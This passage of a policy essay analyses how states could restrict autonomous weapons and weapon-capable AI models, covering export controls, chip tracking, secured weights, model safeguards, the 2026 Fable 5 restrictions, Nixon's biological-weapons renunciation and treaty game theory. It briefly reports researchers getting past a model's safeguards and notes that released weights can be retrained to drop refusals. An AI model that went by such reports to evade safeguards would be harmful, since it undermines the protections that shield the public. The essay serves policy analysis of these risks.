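Controls on shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles (MANPADS) have had mixed results. *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 study by Zeigler, Hou and colleagues for the State Department, found that 57 armed groups had or probably had the missiles, so the controls did not keep them from non-state actors. But attacks on civilian aircraft became rare. The missiles have hit more than 60 civilian planes since 1975 and killed more than 1,000 people, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, and the study found no attempt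 after 2007.

Export rules can explain only part of the decline in attacks, because most of the attacks came before the strict controls of 2003. Zeigler and colleagues link the earlier attacks to Cold War rivalry and the civil wars it fueled. Schroeder reports that governments' shipments to armed groups fell steeply after the Cold War ended. The most effective restriction was probably that states largely stopped giving the missiles to these groups. This gives some support to the third premise, because a power can stop arming groups without anyone else's help. But the powers stopped when they had less reason to arm proxies, and such a reason could return.

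### Applying the same methods to drones

Drones lack most of the features that made shoulder-fired missiles controllable. Every missile comes from a factory that sells to armies, so inspectors can check serial numbers against a list. Exporters could agree to sell missiles only to governments because nobody else had a lawful use for them. A stolen missile can be fired only once, and its battery eventually wears out. Private buyers all over the world can get drones without having to account for them, and a group that steals recognition software can use it on every drone it buys.

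Factory-made autonomous munitions are the exception because they are military products with military buyers, so the Wassenaar rules on missiles could apply to them almost unchanged. States could also improve on those rules. Schroeder describes a proposed lock that would disable a missile unless its owner regularly entered a new code, which would make stolen missiles nearly worthless on the black market. No manufacturer had fitted one by January 2007. A lock should be easier to add to a munition that already runs on software, although soldiers may not trust a weapon that could stop working during a battle.

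Russell's 2022 proposals for civilian drones are the most specific. He wants all manufacturers to check who their customers are, program drones not to fly in forbidden areas, and fit hardware kill switches. Intelligence agencies would watch for anyone who stockpiles components or builds an assembly line. He also wants remotely piloted weapons to have no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, so that a software change alone could not make them autonomous. Professional societies in AI would prohibit their members from developing software that can choose to kill people.

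The precedents Russell cites include the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's rules on nuclear material, American limits on how much uranium a person may buy, and procedures that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons. The comparison with uranium is imperfect. Few private buyers want uranium, so a seller can reasonably ask why someone needs it, but a drone buyer can give many ordinary reasons.

How well these measures would work depends on how many drones a group needs. The FLA used roughly 200 for Gao, including training, and so few would hardly be noticed in the worldwide consumer market. The much larger swarms Russell fears, which could kill tens of thousands of people, would be harder to hide. His proposals would also restrict the right thing, since Lyammouri and Milnes think armed groups in the Sahel lack drones more than skill. So the measures might well prevent a massacre by swarm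 while doing little to stop attacks like the one at Gao.

The proposals have other weaknesses. A kill switch in finished drones would not stop somebody from building a drone without one from parts. Most consumer drones come from China, and American politicians who already worry about depending on Chinese drones would not want a Chinese company to be able to switch them off. Russell expects special-purpose chips to make possible autonomous weapons only a few centimetres across, a million of which would fit in one shipping container. Weapons that small would be much easier to smuggle and to produce in secret.

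### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. The resolution is the main global rule against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state actors, and it binds every UN member, including states that never signed the relevant treaties. States must not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. They must also criminalize attempts to get them, secure related materials, and control exports. A Council committee reviews national reports and arranges assistance but does not impose sanctions.

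Most AI weapons fall outside UN Security Council Resolution 1540. An autonomous drone that carries explosives is a conventional weapon, even if a swarm of them could kill many people. The resolution also doesn't cover an AI model that finds flaws in software. A drone built to spread a nerve agent would count as a means of delivery, but a converted hobby drone probably would not, because the definition includes only systems "specially designed" for that use. This gap matters less because the nerve agent itself would still be illegal.

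A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon is a harder case. Resolution 1540 requires states to control "related materials", which include technology that could help someone design or produce such a weapon, but only if the technology is covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or is on a national control list. A government could therefore bring a dangerous biology model under the resolution by listing it. Until governments do, a state can let a company publish such a model without clearly breaking the rule, even though the state must stop anyone from using it to make a weapon.

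Resolution 1540 could still be a good template for AI weapons. It requires the same controls from weak and strong states, and it adds no duty to disarm. But a state with few customs officers or scientists cannot secure dangerous materials just because the Security Council requires it to, and securing AI models would require even scarcer expertise.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for keeping dangerous AI models from terrorists. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang later became Meta's AI chief. They argue that rival powers can cooperate on this out of self-preservation, as the United States and Russia did when they secured former Soviet nuclear material. Their plan has three parts.

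The first option is to track AI chips as governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. A chip can also measure how long signals take to arrive from several known places and so establish its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to tell which country it is in. It could then shut down if someone had smuggled it. Chips could also require regular authorisation to keep running.

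Chip tracking would make it harder for a rogue developer to train a leading model, but few terrorists would try. They are more likely to use a model that somebody else has trained, which takes far fewer chips. Chip controls could still limit the scale of an attack, because running thousands of copies of a large model takes a lot of computing power. They would matter least for biological weapons, where one person might need only one copy of a model for advice.

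The second restriction is securing the weights of unreleased models. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to limit access to the weights and guard against employees who might leak them. They aim only to stop terrorists and insiders, because they think keeping out a superpower's spies would take years and drive away foreign researchers. In their view, publishing a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival power. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

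The third kind of restriction is safeguards on models that the public can use. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and use filters to block what gets past that training. They can also verify customers' identities, so that a virologist gets help that an anonymous user does not. Hendrycks and colleagues want mandatory government tests and partial liability for developers whose models are used to cause great harm.

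Every safeguard will sometimes fail, so restrictions rely on several. If three safeguards each stopped nine out of ten attempts, and their failures were unrelated, only one attempt in a thousand would succeed. In practice, the failures are often related. For example, someone who steals an AI model's weights can avoid the filters, identity checks and monitoring at once.

### Why a released model cannot be recalled

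When people use a model through a company's website, the weights stay on the company's computers. The company can see what users ask, block some users, fix a faulty safeguard and turn the model off. It loses this control when it publishes the weights, because each downloaded copy works without the company and can be copied again. Deleting the original file doesn't delete the copies, and nobody has a list of who holds them. Releasing a safer version doesn't help either, because anyone who has the old one can keep it.

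Users with enough skill can also retrain the model to comply with dangerous requests, because its learned refusals are stored in the same weights. Hendrycks and colleagues compare released weights to published instructions for a biological weapon, which people could exploit indefinitely.

Publishing a model is harder to reverse than losing track of a missile. A government that regrets giving a militia missiles can try to buy them back, and each one it recovers leaves fewer in circulation. Buying back a copy of a model doesn't help, because the seller can keep another. A developer that delays publication can still publish later, but it can't undo a release. So when a model might be very dangerous, the burden of proof should fall on those who favor releasing it, even if most experts expect it to be harmless.

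However, a released model can become less dangerous over time. A program that finds flaws in today's software is less useful to a criminal once companies repair those flaws. This happens faster in computing than in biology, because people can update software in days but can't update the human immune system in the same way.

### The restrictions of 2026

Governments and companies tested some of these ideas in 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, the version stronger at cybersecurity, only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5, which had much stricter safeguards, to the public.

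Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both versions, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls.

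The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it find several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. But if it is right, attackers could get almost everything the order withheld from other sources, so d was close to zero in the inequality d × H > C.

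Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic had already warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques.

The episode proved that a government can, within hours, cut off a model that a company runs on its own computers, even one with hundreds of millions of users. A government could not have done this to a model with public weights. The episode also showed how disruptive a crude control can be, because people with no connection to cybersecurity lost access too. Limiting only the most dangerous abilities to vetted users causes much less disruption. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned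 a similar approach for its Astra model, releasing it broadly but at first limiting its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted knowledge as well as models. On 5 December they announced jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. Both are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards that governments already want everyone to adopt, and the companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

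The decision did not reflect a general policy of secrecy. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them was of little help to criminals. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, so the case for waiting is much stronger.

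But the companies probably can't keep the findings to themselves for long. Two research groups separately found weaknesses within months of each other, and according to the joint statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Secrecy gives defenders a head start, but how much that helps depends on how quickly everyone else moves to the new standards. Even after they move, messages that spies have already copied will remain vulnerable.

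### What a delay is worth

Evan Ackerman argued in 2015 that nobody could stop armed autonomous robots from existing, which is a persuasive objection to any promise of permanent prevention. Armed groups will get some home-made autonomous drones, and criminals will eventually get models as good as today's best. But a restriction that eventually fails can still prevent a great deal of harm in the meantime, which many critics overlook when they conclude that controls on common technology are futile. Hendrycks and colleagues defend their plan on these grounds. They accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution, but think it would give governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

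An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a new AI weapon would do 100 units of harm in the coming year if it spread now, and that better defences cut the harm by a fifth each year, whether or not the weapon has spread. The yearly harm would be 100, then 80, then 64, and so on, for a total of 500. A three-year delay avoids the first three years' harm, which is 244, or 49 per cent of the total. More generally, if a share r of the harm remains from each year to the next, a delay of T years averts a share

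d = 1 − r^T.

A power that expected 500 units of harm should therefore accept burdens equivalent to up to 244 units for the three-year delay, even though the weapon spreads in the end. If defences never improved, the harm would stay at 100 units a year, and the same delay would avert only 300 of 2,000 units over 20 years, or 15 per cent. The benefit of delay therefore depends largely on defenders using the time to improve their defences.

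Restrictions can also slow defenders, who need capable models to find and repair flaws. Hugging Face's experience with closed American models shows that safeguards can obstruct this work. If defences improved by only a tenth each year during the delay, and by a fifth each year afterwards, the delay would avert 27 per cent of the harm instead of 49 per cent. This is a good reason to give trusted defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, instead of withholding a model from everyone.

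A three-year delay is probably too optimistic for cyberattacks, since Zhipu's open model roughly matched Mythos Preview after five months. In the example, a five-month delay averts about 9 per cent of the harm. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a joint statement from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries: "The timeline is not years, it is months".

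Even a few months' delay can help if defenders use it well. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that AI companies and others signed a letter in August 2026 urging organisations to use the "defenders' window" to repair weaknesses that had built up for years. A few months is enough time for a bank to install a software update, but not for a country to prepare for an epidemic. A useful delay for models that could help make biological weapons would have to last years, and a single developer could end it by publishing its model's weights.

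## Whether restricting others requires giving up weapons of one's own

Export controls, secured model weights and inspected stockpiles limit what others can get. A power could adopt all of them and still build as many autonomous weapons as it likes. Russell and Tegmark want the powers to give up lethal autonomous weapons themselves, and they think self-interest supports this too. But a power can have an interest in keeping a weapon from others without having an interest in giving it up. The United States, for example, has worked for decades to keep nuclear weapons from other countries while keeping its own.

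Renunciation therefore has to pass the cost test in the fourth premise separately. Suppose that controls on other people's access avert a share d₁ of the harm H at a cost C₁, and that adding renunciation raises the share to d₂ and the cost to C₂. Renunciation is worth adding only if

(d₂ − d₁) × H > C₂ − C₁.

Suppose a power faces 100 units of harm from AI weapons in the hands of non-state actors. Controls alone would prevent 30 units of that harm and cause the power 5 units of other losses. Controls combined with giving up its own weapons would prevent 40 units and cause 25 units of losses. The combination would leave the power 15 units better off than doing nothing, but controls alone would leave it 25 units better off. So even a good argument for the combination may not give a power a reason to disarm.

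### How renunciation could slow the spread

Non-state actors cannot get a weapon from an army if no army owns it. Looters in Iraq and Libya got shoulder-fired missiles because governments had stockpiled them, and the 2015 open letter predicted the same for autonomous weapons. Producing weapons also creates software and test data that can leak, and engineers who know what works.

How much use an outsider could make of captured or stolen weapons technology depends on its design. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* describes a hypothetical autonomous American fighter jet in 2050. An enemy might capture one, or someone might smuggle out its control software on a hard drive. But if engineers had tuned the software to that jet's engines and weapons, it could be useless in anything else. Small munitions have more in common with one another and with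 commercial drones, so their software would probably need fewer changes to be reused.

Renouncing a weapon also puts a government in a better position to object when others build it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against American biological weapons in the 1960s, explained this in the Future of Life Institute podcast *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019). He wanted the United States to be able to make other countries stop their programmes, "which we couldn't very well do if we were doing it ourselves". That required a treaty. He thought some countries might cheat, but that a treaty would give others grounds to pursue them and would discourage many countries from starting programmes.

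Finally, a ban would take away manufacturers' government customers. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* reports that many venture capital groups expect autonomous weapons to be profitable. Few of them would pay for a factory if no government could buy its products, and militias alone are unlikely to support mass production. This is the best argument for Russell's step from controlling sales to banning the weapons. However, a ban would have this effect only if most of the large buyers joined. China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States have not signed the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines, so a manufacturer can still sell mines to some of the world's biggest armies.

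### Why it might not be worth the cost

If one power gives up autonomous weapons and its rivals don't, the rivals' weapons can still leak to non-state actors. The power that disarmed has removed only part of the supply and accepted a military disadvantage, which could be serious. According to Computer Weekly, wargamers think that defending Taiwan against a Chinese invasion would take a large, layered force of autonomous anti-aircraft and anti-ship weapons.

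Some autonomous weapons are defensive. The National Interest notes that systems for shooting down rockets and mortar shells may count as autonomous weapons, depending on the details. It suggests that the United States might even encourage other countries to get such systems to protect infrastructure from attacks by many drones at once. A power that renounced every autonomous weapon could therefore lose some of its protection against the militias it fears. Armies also need experience with attack drones to learn how to stop them, although they could get much of it from a small test fleet.

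If states gave up their own AI weapons, it would do little to keep non-state groups from getting crude ones, which RUSI found a group can make for itself. It would do more to keep them from getting reliable weapons made in large numbers, but those are the weapons armies most want to keep.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

The United States once gave up an entire class of cheap weapons before any treaty required it to. If a dominant power has ever acted on Tegmark's argument, this should be the example.

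Meselson had made essentially the same argument half a century earlier. In the early 1960s he spent a summer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre in Maryland. His guide showed him a building where the Army made anthrax. When Meselson asked why, the guide said that biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson soon decided that this was a reason to stop making them, because a country that already had nuclear weapons should want weapons of mass destruction to be "so expensive that no one can afford them but us", or so expensive that nobody could afford them at all.

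He told this story in 2019, so it is better evidence of why he campaigned than of what persuaded the government. The events of 1969 are a better guide to the government's reasons.

At that time the United States had signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, but the Senate had never ratified it. The budget for both kinds of weapon had reached $413 million by 1968, and the Army had stockpiled the agents that cause anthrax and several other diseases. The programme was so secret that most members of Congress knew little about it. In 1966 thousands of scientists signed a petition that Meselson had organised, asking President Lyndon Johnson to preserve the barriers against their use. Johnson did not respond publicly, and the policy stayed the same.

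An accident in 1968 had more effect. The Army released a cloud of nerve agent at a testing ground in Utah, and about 3,000 sheep died nearby. Television reports followed in early 1969, and Congress began to ask questions. On 30 April Meselson told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that biological weapons were "totally unpredictable" and would not be useful to a country with nuclear weapons. That day Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wrote to Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, asking for a review of the whole programme. In July Britain proposed an international ban on biological weapons alone, which made it easier to consider them separately from chemical ones.

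The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the biological programme and expand the chemical one. They suggested that the Soviet Union was working on both, and they wanted to be able to retaliate in kind rather than with nuclear weapons. The president's science advisers, influenced by Meselson, disagreed. They argued that biological weapons were unpredictable, difficult to store and slow to take effect, so they would add little for a nuclear power. The Pentagon's own analysts largely agreed in a report and recommended only the research needed for defence. Laird then withdrew the Joint Chiefs' report.

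By the final meeting of the National Security Council on 18 November, only General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, still argued for keeping biological weapons, and he did not press the point. Lee DuBridge, the science adviser, said there was great public interest in the subject and that "the value of a BW retaliatory capability is not clear". Nixon sided with the majority and added that "the public relations aspect is very important". A week later he announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research.

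### How much the fear of cheap weapons mattered

The fear that weaker actors would get cheap weapons was at most a secondary reason for the decision. Meselson recalls including all his arguments in the first paper he wrote for Kissinger, so this one probably reached the White House. But the agencies and the president's advisers argued mainly about whether the United States needed the weapons to retaliate and what the public would think. Later scholars have emphasised television coverage, diplomatic pressure and the influence of scientists. James Revill, a historian of biological disarmament, has suggested Nixon may have wanted to distract attention from the Vietnam War.

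Those who did worry about cheap weapons were not thinking much about terrorists, either. Meselson says terrorism "wasn't much on anybody's radar" until later. He worried about those who could not afford nuclear weapons, which in the 1960s mostly meant other countries.

The belief that biological weapons were useless had much more influence. According to Meselson, none of the armed services wanted them. The Air Force could not calculate how many planes it would need to kill a given number of people, the Army feared infecting its own soldiers, and the Navy had to keep its ships clean. The people who developed the weapons had friends in Congress who kept funding the work, but the office in charge was so unimportant that its officers rarely rose above colonel.

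The government's treatment of chemical weapons is even better evidence. They were also fairly cheap, but they seemed useful, and Nixon kept them in 1969 when he renounced biological weapons, which seemed useless. The accident in Utah had involved a chemical weapon, so public anger was at least as much about chemical weapons as biological ones. Yet nearly all of Nixon's advisers wanted to keep them, and even Meselson thought the United States needed them until it could be fairly sure that the Soviet Union would give up its own. If only one side has chemical weapons, it can force the other side's soldiers to fight in masks and protective clothing, which slows them down. The United States signed a treaty banning chemical weapons only in 1993, when it could get one with compulsory inspections.

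Nixon's later decision on toxins gives some support to the view that stigma can restrain a power. Toxins are poisons that living things make, although chemists can synthesise some of them. Nixon was advised to renounce natural toxins and keep synthetic ones. Meselson wrote a paper against this, borrowing a *Washington Post* editorial's question about how the president could "renounce typhoid only to embrace Botulism". According to Meselson, Kissinger said that this point about the president's credibility decided the matter. Having renounced one kind of weapon, Nixon found it embarrassing to keep another that looked much the same, but he gave up very little by renouncing either.

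The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, whereas the Geneva Protocol had banned only their use. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly continued its weapons programme. The convention has no routine inspections that might have exposed this. It allows a kind of challenge inspection, but in 2019 Meselson said nobody had ever carried one out.

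After the United States stopped producing germs and expertise that might leak, the Soviet Union went on producing both, so the risk of a leak remained. The convention did not stop Aum Shinrikyo from trying to make biological weapons either, although it may have made it harder for such groups to find a government willing to help. The United States still had little reason to regret its decision, because it could deter a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons and its own armed services did not want the weapons it gave up. In the inequality, C₂ − C₁ was close to zero, so renunciation could make sense even if it prevented only a little harm.

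### A weapon that armies want

Autonomous weapons are different because armed forces expect to win battles with them. They can make up for a shortage of soldiers, and they are cheap enough for an army to lose in large numbers. Computer Weekly quotes Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, as saying that pairing people with machines could restore some of the American military's lost advantage in numbers. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, the US vows to dominate autonomous weapons, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Tegmark asked Meselson what people who want to ban autonomous weapons could learn from the campaign against biological ones. Meselson said that treaties on "war between robots" might be much more difficult, but that he had not thought about it enough to have an opinion.

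Supporters of a ban can reply that autonomous weapons are unpredictable too. A weapon that misidentifies its target wastes ammunition, endangers friendly soldiers and could escalate a crisis by accident. Computer Weekly describes a Ukrainian company's autonomous machine gun that fired indiscriminately after somebody jammed its radio signals. This is a good reason to be slow to field such weapons. But engineers can make a machine more predictable through testing, as they never could with the wind or an infection, so the objection is likely to weaken as the technology improves. Some governments may not care about errors anyway, as Syria's did not when it used chemical weapons in its civil war.

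The answer is different for weapon-capable models, and it depends on the weapon. Military powers use cyberattacks, so giving up the models that help with them would weaken them militarily, and they would not consider giving up general-purpose AI. But they have already renounced biological weapons, so a government that keeps a dangerous biology model from the public loses some benefits for medicine and industry but no weapon it can lawfully have. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposed ban on publishing such models would therefore require very little military sacrifice, which makes it much easier to defend on grounds of self-interest than a ban on autonomous weapons.

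### Limits on particular types

A power can give up some autonomous weapons and keep others. The National Interest recommends that the United States decide case by case, according to a weapon's military value, its effect on the balance of power and how easily others could get it. The United States would share some autonomous weapons with allies. It would try hard to stop the spread of others and might accept binding limits on its own use of them.

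The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations, wants states to ban weapons that don't allow meaningful human control and that target people on the basis of sensor data alone. States could keep other autonomous weapons under rules that preserve human control. Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who studies military AI, has suggested that autonomous weapons may be acceptable if their users limit the area, the time and the targets. Both proposals respond to worries about civilians and responsibility, but they could also affect proliferation.

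The most promising candidate for a ban is the mass anti-personnel swarm, a very large number of small autonomous drones that seek out people. These swarms are the main reason Russell fears a new weapon of mass destruction. The United States and China would probably give up less by banning them than by banning any other important type of AI weapon, because a war over Taiwan would be fought largely with ships, aircraft and missiles. Both countries would also have much to fear from terrorists using such swarms, since cities are full of undefended people. An army in a long land war, such as Russia's, would give up more.

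Two problems limit what such a ban could do. First, software that recognises people is easier to write than software that recognises partly hidden tanks in bad weather, so drones that target people are the type armed groups could most easily make for themselves. The ban would help mainly by preventing factories from making millions of these drones, which could still be very valuable because most of the catastrophe Russell describes depends on large numbers. Second, a factory that makes anti-vehicle drones might use new software to convert them to target people, and an inspector could not easily tell by looking at a drone what it will attack.

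A ban's scope also matters. A rule against using anti-personnel swarms would protect civilians from armies that obey it, but governments could still stockpile the swarms, and thieves and corrupt officers could still sell them. To slow proliferation, a rule has to cover production, stocks and transfers, as the Biological Weapons Convention does and the Geneva Protocol does not. Voluntary norms for responsible use may well make armies more careful, but they would do little to keep a weapon from someone who steals it. Critics often say that a binding treaty is too ambitious and that such norms would achieve more. Computer Weekly makes this case, and points to an American declaration on military AI that 50 countries had endorsed by 2024.

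The plausibility of the fourth premise therefore depends on the restriction. It is most plausible for controls on sales, storage and dangerous biology models, which let the powers keep the weapons they value. It is also plausible for a ban on mass anti-personnel swarms, at least for the United States and China, if each can expect the other to comply. It is probably false at present for a ban on all autonomous weapons, because the powers would lose weapons of great use in a war with each other, and the extra protection from armed groups looks small by comparison.

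### What the Geneva conference decided

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed binding rules for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any one party can block an agreement. Support for negotiations has grown quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations in September 2025. By August 2026 the number was over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The coalition counted 98 at the November conference, but this includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding agreement.

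The military powers have moved away from international commitments on military AI. At a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, the United States joined more than 60 countries in supporting a non-binding plan. At the next summit, in Spain, it refused to sign the joint declaration, as did China, Russia and Israel. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed. Hiebert calls China's position strategically ambiguous because the country has expressed "on-and-off support" for some kind of ban while its army tries to automate nearly every part of warfare.

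The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia also argued existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

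The parties agreed that their group of experts would "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but did not agree that it would be binding. Once the experts have drafted the text, they will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The group's earlier draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), also leaves this question open, setting out possible elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature". Because the consensus rule still applies, Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol in 2028, as they blocked a clear mandate for one in 2026.

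The Swiss chair of the conference called the result a significant achievement, but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Tegmark complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that AI weapons are likely to proliferate. She is probably right that more groups will get them in the next two years, although a treaty between states would have prevented only part of it.

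The eventual agreement's effect on proliferation will depend on its content as well as its legal force. The Swiss foreign ministry describes it as an instrument "aimed at regulating the use" of these weapons (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). A binding protocol that covered only use would still leave the powers free to produce, store and export the weapons.

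Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want countries to consider negotiating outside the current UN framework. The countries that favour binding rules could write a treaty without Russian or American consent, as supporters of the landmine ban did. They could stop producing the weapons and refuse to sell them to anyone. The treaty would not bind the powers that stayed out, probably including those with the largest arsenals.

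## Whether rival powers can restrict the weapons together

Powers that stay out of a treaty can still agree among themselves to keep AI weapons from armed groups. The fifth premise is that they can do this well enough to matter. A power that restricts alone may lose sales and influence while the same groups find another supplier. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted nuclear weapons together while preparing to fight each other. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not yet agreed to restrict anything.

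### If one supplier is enough

Suppose that two powers can each restrict a weapon or let it spread. A power that restricts it loses c, mostly through enforcement and the burden on its own industry. A power that lets it spread gains b, for example through sales, influence or a better-armed proxy. If either power lets it spread, armed groups get it and both powers suffer harm H. This fits a weapon-capable model with public weights fairly well, because a single release puts it within everyone's reach.

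With the invented values H = 10, b = 2 and c = 1, one power's results look like this:

| | The other power restricts | The other power allows spread |
|---|---|---|
| It restricts | −1 | −11 |
| It allows spread | −8 | −8 |

If the other power allows the weapon to spread, this one should do the same. Armed groups will get the weapon anyway, and restricting it would only make the power 3 units worse off. If the other power restricts, this one should restrict too, because it gives up 3 units to avoid a harm of 10. Restricting therefore pays only when the other power also restricts and

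H > b + c.

Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Both powers like joint restriction best, so neither is tempted to cheat, but each needs to be confident that the other will restrict too. If a power thinks the other will restrict with probability p, it should restrict when p × H > b + c. In the example, p only has to be above 0.3, so even rivals who distrust each other might both restrict.

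A third supplier makes this harder. Suppose that someone else supplies the weapon with probability q whatever the two powers do. Restricting together then prevents the harm only if the third party holds back, and the condition becomes

(1 − q) × H > b + c.

With the same numbers, restriction is worthwhile only if q is below 0.7. A higher q also means that a power must be surer that its rival will restrict. If q is 0.5, it must be more than 60 per cent sure, instead of 30. And q rises quickly with the number of possible suppliers. If each had an independent one in five chance of supplying the weapon, five suppliers would bring q to about 0.67, and a sixth would bring it to about 0.74, at which point the two powers would no longer have a reason to restrict.

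Real powers also differ in how much they gain from letting the weapon spread. If one of them gains 10, then b + c is greater than H, and that power will supply the weapon even if it trusts its rival completely. Iran may have been in this position when it armed the Houthis.

### If every supplier adds to the harm

Factory-made drones need a different model, because an armed group with two suppliers can get more drones than a group with one. In this model, each power that allows the drones to spread adds harm h to both powers. A power that restricts them avoids h whatever its rival does, so it gains from restricting alone if h > b + c. If both restrict, each avoids 2h, so both gain if 2h > b + c.

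The powers face a prisoner's dilemma when b + c lies between h and 2h. With h = 2 and b and c as before, each power ends up at −1 if both restrict and at −2 if both supply. If only one supplies, it ends up at 0 and its rival at −3. Each power does better by supplying, whether or not its rival restricts, so both supply and end up worse off than if both had restricted.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a power gains by supplying weapons even when it is certain that its rival won't, so trust isn't enough and each power has to expect some punishment for supplying. If the powers face the same choice every year, each can threaten to resume supplying for good once the other cheats. In the example, a power that cheats gains 1 unit in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so the threat can deter cheating if each power gives every year at least half the weight of the year before. The powers must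 also be able to detect each other's cheating, and a government that arms a proxy usually tries to hide it.

Both models assume that the powers already know what they would be agreeing to. The political scientist James Fearon points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a treaty can always be arranged in many ways, and that states must bargain over which to adopt before they can enforce it. Two governments may therefore both prefer several agreements to none and still fail to settle on one. For example, a ban on publishing the most capable models would burden China more, since its developers mostly publish theirs, while strict licensing of every leading model would probably burden American companies more.

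### How the superpowers restricted nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five countries as nuclear powers and bars its other members from getting nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty promised those members help with peaceful nuclear energy and eventual disarmament by the five. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) explains that the rules had to satisfy the core interests of countries without the bomb while tolerating, at least for a time, those that had it. The treaty had 57 members at the end of 1970 and has 191 today. More than 30 countries have explored getting nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

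Some scholars see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a cartel, through which the superpowers imposed unequal rules on everyone else. Others see a grand bargain that most countries accepted because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in a 2015 article in the *Journal of Politics*, argue that it had to be both. A few countries wanted the bomb whatever the consequences, so the superpowers had to coerce them, which was practical only because most countries complied voluntarily. Coercion also encouraged voluntary compliance. Hal Brands, one of the historians who discuss the article in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), stresses that countries were readier to forgo the bomb if they expected the great powers to stop their neighbours from building one.

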